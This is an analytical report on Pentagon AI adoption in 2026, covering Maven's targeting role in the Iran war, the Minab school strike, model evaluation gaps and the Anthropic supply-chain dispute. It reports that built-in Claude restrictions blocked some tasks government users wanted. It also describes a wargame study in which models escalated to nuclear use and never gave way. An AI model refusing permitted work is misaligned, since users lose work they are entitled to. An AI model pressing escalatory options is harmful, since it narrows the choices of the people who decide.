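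The division is unlikely to grow soon. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the CDAO, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the official in charge of research. CDAO officials told GAO they didn't expect to fill the vacancies during the restructuring. The Pentagon as a whole lost 82,940 civilian employees, or 10.7 percent, between December 2024 and January 2026, according to DefenseScoop. The Pentagon has accepted GAO's recommendations to write a charter for the council and deal with the division's staffing. But Bot Mutiny reports that GAO's earlier workforce recommendations, including one to finish defining and identifying the Pentagon's AI workforce, were still open in May 2026. Until the Pentagon finishes that work, it can't say how many more AI specialists it needs.

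### What happened after the waivers

The number of people using commercial AI tools at the Pentagon rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. Emil Michael, who runs the Barrier Removal Board, gave these figures at a think-tank event, and Rogelberg (2026) reported them in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*. The June total is about 43 percent of the department's 3.5 million people.

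The department presents this as a success and can point to some work that AI has sped up. Michael said staff could load the source papers into a model and have it draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Jacob Glassman, another Pentagon official, asked a short-staffed team to write a congressional report with GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot platform. A week later, the team told him it was the best report they had written in five years. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), the CDAO's acting principal deputy, Andrew Mapes, credits the reorganization with letting the office move much faster.

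These claims are plausible, since current models are good at drafting long reports from many documents. But they are officials' accounts of their own programs, and no outsider has compared the reports with older ones. The saving is also modest. Congress required about 1,400 reports from the department in 2020, and if AI saved 195 hours on each, that would be 273,000 hours a year, the work of about 130 full-time staff. Any larger benefits would have to come from the other things that 1.5 million people do with these tools, and the department hasn't published figures on that.

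The growth is also hard to credit to the waivers. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025, a month before the board existed, and the platform's launch probably explains most of the increase. In July 2025, the Pentagon had already signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, using a type of agreement that Congress had long exempted from the ordinary purchasing rules. Once officials have authorized a chatbot platform, any number of people can use it without another authority to operate.

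A better argument for the new approach comes from the Pentagon's most highly classified networks. On May 1, 2026, the department raised the number of companies authorized to supply frontier models there from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Evidently, the Pentagon can approve vendors quickly when its leaders want to. They had an unusually strong motive, however, because they had fallen out with Anthropic. As of September, officials planned to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

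The harder projects have gone less well. Hegseth wanted first demonstrations of his seven lead projects by July 2026. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed the deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status. Theirs appears to be the only published account of this, and work on the projects had continued. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in early June the CDAO chose 25 companies for an event in Swarm Forge, a project that tries out new ways of fighting with AI. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reports that later that month the department announced the launch of Agent Network, which is meant to help with battle management and targeting. But a launch announcement doesn't show that a system works, as a demonstration is meant to.

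Six months was a short time for projects like these, so missing the deadline doesn't prove much about their quality. But Hegseth had given the lead projects a board that could waive the department's own rules, and if those rules had been the main obstacle, the projects should have moved faster. Another possible explanation is a lack of funding, which Lackey (2026) blames in *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* and which the board can't supply.

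### Who can check the models?

Kane and Chaudhry think many of the barriers were long overdue for removal, but that a lack of capacity now holds the Pentagon back. The board, they write, "cannot waive its way out of a capacity problem". The department is short of skilled people, computing power, usable data and the means to evaluate models. Its security approvals are also still slow, and an engineer needs most of a year to get a clearance. Data are scarce partly because contracts often don't give the Pentagon the right to train AI on data from its own operations, much as FEMA lacked the right to share its damage assessments.

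They consider evaluation the most serious gap. The Pentagon relies largely on benchmarks that vendors supply. The last published comparison of Maven's accuracy with that of human analysts dates from 2024, before the military used it on a large scale in the 2026 war with Iran. The 2026 defense authorization act provided for a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate AI and a committee to oversee it. By August, the deadlines for all three had passed, and the department had set up none of them.

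Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, so he may be inclined to favor more evaluation. The stronger objection is that the number of users grew nearly nineteenfold in six months, which could not have happened if a shortage of evaluators were holding up adoption. Office workers evidently try chatbots without waiting for test results.

The argument works better for military jobs in which a mistake can kill people. Kane and Chaudhry expect operators to avoid systems they don't trust, and after the Patriot shootings of 2003 commanders barred the Army's crews from firing without permission. However, nobody seems to have documented a unit refusing a new AI model because it lacked test results. The nearest evidence comes from business, where only 9 percent of workers in an April 2026 survey trusted AI with complex tasks (Rogelberg). Operators are at least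 as likely to trust AI too much, a problem known as automation bias, which would make adoption look like a success.

Published benchmarks can't replace a buyer's own tests. Kane and Chaudhry cite one called HalluLens, on which frontier models made up answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. It came out in 2025, so the models it tested are several releases old, and today's may do much better. Buyers have to test each new model on tasks that resemble their own work. FEMA's staff found that their damage-assessment model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions missing from its training images. They didn't write this down, so another FEMA office using the same contract after a different disaster might not have known.

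This kind of testing need not take long. GSA runs the leading models through a fixed set of tests for USAi, its chatbot service for federal agencies, partly to find out whether a new version is worth its higher price. Maven's managers gave several vendors small contracts and tried their products before committing to larger contracts. The White House budget office advises agencies to test with data that the vendor has never seen and that resemble the data in real use. For the cargo drone, the army could keep a private set of a few thousand photographs of landing sites, including snow-covered roofs, and test each new vision model on them in an afternoon. It would first need staff to collect and label the photographs.

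## AI models in US military operations in 2026

In 2026 the Pentagon used Maven to help choose targets in a war, though the last published comparison of the system with human analysts dates from 2024. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's AI models. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and American planners used one of those models, Claude, because Palantir had built it into Maven.

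### From a yellow box to a strike

Project Maven began in 2017, when the Pentagon's drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Palantir, a data company, later became the main contractor and built the Maven Smart System, which shows satellite and drone images, radar data, signals intelligence and the positions of friendly forces on a single map. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, fed the system data from 179 sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Drew Cukor, the project's first director, said people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it.

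Suppose a drone films a truck park. A computer-vision model trained on labeled images draws a yellow box around what it classifies as a missile launcher. An analyst confirms or rejects the label. If a user then selects the launcher as a target, an algorithm uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

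The language model is in another layer, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. Analysts can ask it questions in plain English, have it work through uploaded documents, or build an assistant for a recurring task. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's technology chief at the Pentagon's mapping agency, said language models can also take in thousands of detections from the vision models, find patterns over time and help develop courses of action. Since the vision model finds the launcher in the picture, the language model is more likely to go wrong by summarizing a report badly or ranking a target too high based on an old document.

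The claims for Maven are about speed. An unnamed official at the mapping agency said that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it another five times faster. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps worked as fast as the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell of more than 2,000 people, but nobody compared how many mistakes the two groups made. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but all the evidence it gives is about speed.

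### What the Iran figures count

Senior American officials confirmed that the military relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and to help choose weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The numbers are harder to establish because people have used the same figures to describe different things.

The best-known figure is 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which Central Command gave as the number struck, according to Vision of Humanity, a peace-research site. Kane and Chaudhry make a much larger claim about the AI's role, writing that the command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly that many targets. The press account of Maven's role came from three unnamed people familiar with the system, according to a summary on OODA Loop. The Jerusalem Post repeated a report that Claude suggested hundreds of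 targets during the planning and gave their precise coordinates. No official appears to have said how many of the 1,000 first came from software and how many were already on planners' lists.

The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck over the whole 38-day campaign. Kane and Chaudhry give the same figure as the number of strikes, but one target can be struck more than once.

If the first day accounts for 1,000 of the 13,000, the other 37 days averaged about 320. That fits a CSIS estimate, reported by Al-Monitor (2026), that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* puts the program's capacity at 5,000 targets a day. If so, the military used less than a tenth of that capacity for most of the war. The supply of aircraft, munitions and worthwhile targets probably limited the pace more than software speed did, so faster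 software would have added little.

The high first-day total is also partly due to preparation, since air forces normally choose their opening targets well in advance. CSIS calls the total of 1,000 a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase in 2003. Both sources attribute these increases to Maven, but better bombs, more aircraft or a different enemy may explain part of them.

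None of these figures measures military effect. A destroyed radar that Iran needed and an empty shed each count as one target. Iran was still attacking Kuwait with aircraft, missiles and drones on the third day of the war, though its attacks might have been heavier without the strikes. Measuring Maven's contribution would require comparing the campaign with one run without it, or at least showing which strikes depended on it. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on Maven's performance.

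### The school in Minab

On the first morning, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The Arms Control Association puts the death toll at more than 170. American officials told the *New York Times* that an investigation, which was not yet complete, had found the United States responsible. According to media reports, the school building was once part of a military complex.

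The military opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members who took part in the strike. In July CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The same month members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Reuters, 2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have released them by early December.

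Public information about the causes therefore comes from leaks. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in the unreleased review, who said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, summarizes Bloomberg's report, but its headline goes further than its text. The officials described overreliance on AI as one of four factors, and nobody has published how much each mattered.

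Public evidence doesn't establish that Maven or Claude put the school on the target list, or that either failed to flag it. A planner working without AI from the same outdated records could have made the same mistake. If a database still lists a building as military, a model that ranks its entries will repeat the error, however well it ranks them. The military allegedly relied on AI for checks that used to take analysts hours. If so, the faster software would have done harm by removing the time in which someone might have noticed a playground in a recent photograph.

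Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that people would always make the final decisions about what to shoot, according to RTÉ. Even if that is true, it reveals little about how closely they checked each target. If 20 analysts each spent a full 12-hour shift on review, they could give 1,000 targets about 14 minutes apiece. That is enough time to compare a label with a new satellite image if one is already available, but not to order one and wait for it. The military hasn't said how many people reviewed the first day's targets or for how long, so it is impossible to know whether automation bias played a part.

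The staffing cuts may matter as much as the software. A 2022 plan had placed specialists in the Pentagon and its commands to help prevent civilian deaths. They keep track of schools, hospitals and other protected sites, question targets near them, and study past mistakes. By September 2026, Erfan writes, the Pentagon had "gutted" its civilian-protection office. Its staff are meant to catch changes such as a military building becoming a school, but no one has published a finding that they would have caught this one. Their workload also grows with the number of targets, so the Pentagon cut these checks just as it was buying software that made them more necessary.

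None of the rules that the Pentagon has cut for AI clearly covers the Minab strike. Directive 3000.09 requires senior review of weapons that select targets on their own, but people selected the targets in this strike. The operational testing law would require testing whether Maven works for typical users in realistic conditions, but Maven could have passed a test with up-to-date data and then failed on old data. A test that deliberately included outdated records would have been more useful, because it would have shown whether reviewers notice them.

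### How reliable the models are

A fair test of Maven would use past targets for which investigators have since established what was there. If the system and its reviewers made no mistakes on 3,000 of them, the Pentagon could be 95 percent confident that the true error rate was below one in 1,000. An error rate of one in 1,000 would still mean about 13 mistakes in 13,000 targets. The war in Iran gave the Pentagon far more recent cases than such a test needs, though the test would have to exclude those where the strike destroyed the evidence.

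The Pentagon tests models before use. Each time the department wants to deploy a new version of Claude, it and cloud companies examine the model's security, give it prompts that mimic real work, and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest public record of the dispute described below. The department hasn't published the results, which would be the best evidence of how these models perform in military tasks.

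The most informative judgments available on how well these models perform come from people with a stake in the answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon in early 2026 that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. A company seldom tells a customer that its product isn't good enough for a job, so the statement deserves some weight, although Anthropic also builds its reputation on caution. Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite". Both could be right, since a model can be excellent at sorting intelligence reports and unfit to pick targets alone. Anthropic has since replaced the models they were describing.

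Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster, as Vincent reported. Users' preferences are useful to know, but people can prefer a model that is often wrong, especially if it answers quickly. Michael had also led the department's case against Anthropic, so he had reason to praise the replacements.

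Wargames are the main source of published evidence on how models behave in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models from 2025 (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In 95 percent of the games at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, and no model chose to give way completely. The result is alarming but hard to apply, because the models played heads of state, a job nobody proposes to give them. Payne also had no human players for comparison, and no real lives were at stake in the games.

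The study is relevant to Maven's language model, which may suggest courses of action. If a model leans toward escalation, an officer who asks it for three options might get three forceful ones. Even if the officer rejected them all, it would be hard to notice that a more restrained option was missing. The models Payne tested are already several releases old, though, and a newer one might be more or less prone to escalation.

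Kane and Chaudhry worry that models present weak recommendations as fluently as strong ones, with equally exact coordinates, so a reader can't tell from the presentation which are weak.

### The dispute over Claude

American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. Under the terms for national-security customers, they could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.

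In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law doesn't account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

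The Pentagon held that elected leaders and commanders decide how to use lawful tools, and that no supplier may veto their decisions. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either of the forbidden uses, according to WFMD. If so, the limits would have barely restricted the military in the near term, and the dispute was mainly about who decides. But the department's own directive allows autonomous weapons after review, so it had a reason to keep that option. The boundary could also be unclear in practice. A drone that a person aims but that steers itself for the last few hundred meters might or might not count as lethal autonomous warfare, and a commander wouldn't want to have to ask a company's lawyers.

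On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day Trump told all agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on March 3. On March 4 Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

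Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. The California court temporarily blocked the measures in March, in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, and ruled for Anthropic on most claims in August. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation in April, during the war, and upheld it in September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the appeals court's opinion.

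| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national-security system | Any person who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
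| Late notice to Anthropic | Violated its right to due process | Did it no harm |
| Decision | Set the designation aside | Upheld the designation, 2 to 1 |

The courts disagreed about the Pentagon's motives, but much of the difference in outcome comes from the legal definitions. The majority held that the question under the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deliberate subversion, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Neither court had to decide whether Claude was fit for autonomous weapons. The California court also said that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, which would have ended the dispute over terms without a designation.

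On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The court had not decided by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court agrees to rehear the case, the designation under the 2018 law stands, and the Pentagon and its contractors can't use Claude in the department's systems.

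### Vendor limits or a single vendor

The strongest argument against vendor limits is uncertainty about whether the software will be available when the military needs it. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California court gave too little weight to what happens when a supplier of critical software keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. A crew with 90 seconds to stop a missile would not have time to call. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. Michael took this as a sign that the company might disable its software.

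There is little evidence, though, that the limits hampered any operation. Amodei confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation its executive had asked about. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks government users wanted. The California court's example involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

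The concern that Anthropic could sabotage a mission in progress was weaker than it first looked. Anthropic can't change or shut down a Claude model once the military has installed it, and the government dropped most of its argument about secret access. The appeals court's majority raised a stronger version of the concern, that a future model might refuse work the current one does. The military will want each new model, since the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", and Anthropic trains each one.

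The risk of hidden biases is real, and it applies to every company that trains a model, including one that has signed an "any lawful use" clause. The clause gives the Pentagon a right to use the model but no information about how it will behave. The Pentagon can get that information by testing each version before installing it. The California court noted that the Pentagon's record didn't explain why such testing would fail to reveal hidden biases. Thorough evaluation would therefore address the danger the Pentagon described, but it is hard to fit into the Pentagon's own 30-day deadline for new models.

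The harm from depending on one supplier is better documented. Michael called that dependence a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, because the Pentagon would have been stuck if its only model had fallen behind. Earlier in the year, he had said he couldn't simply switch on other models because fitting one into classified systems takes a lot of work. The department gave itself 180 days from early March to remove Anthropic's products. On September 10, about a week after that period ended, Michael said the move was 90 percent complete, though Maven had switched "months ago". If Anthropic had walked away in February instead of offering to help with a transition, Maven's users might have had no language model in the first weeks of the war.

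It is unclear how much replacing Claude hurt military operations. Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with no operational impact. Palantir sells Maven, so it has an interest in saying this. If Sankar is right, the military never needed Claude badly enough for Anthropic to hold it hostage. One unnamed official told DefenseScoop that 20 minutes with Claude at home could match four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's chatbot platform, which didn't let users build agents or connect it to their email, so the comparison doesn't show that losing Claude caused the gap.

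The designation may also have made other suppliers warier. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Vincent reported in October that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials argued the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors". So far the big AI companies haven't stayed away. In May, the Pentagon went from one approved vendor on its most secret networks to eight. Smaller firms with less money for lawyers might stay away, but nobody has counted how many have.

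With eight vendors, the Pentagon or any one company can refuse the other's terms without the Pentagon losing access to the technology. The department also has more models to test, and Kane and Chaudhry report that it has not added evaluators to match. If each vendor released a new model every three months, the department would have to evaluate 32 a year, or one every 11 days.
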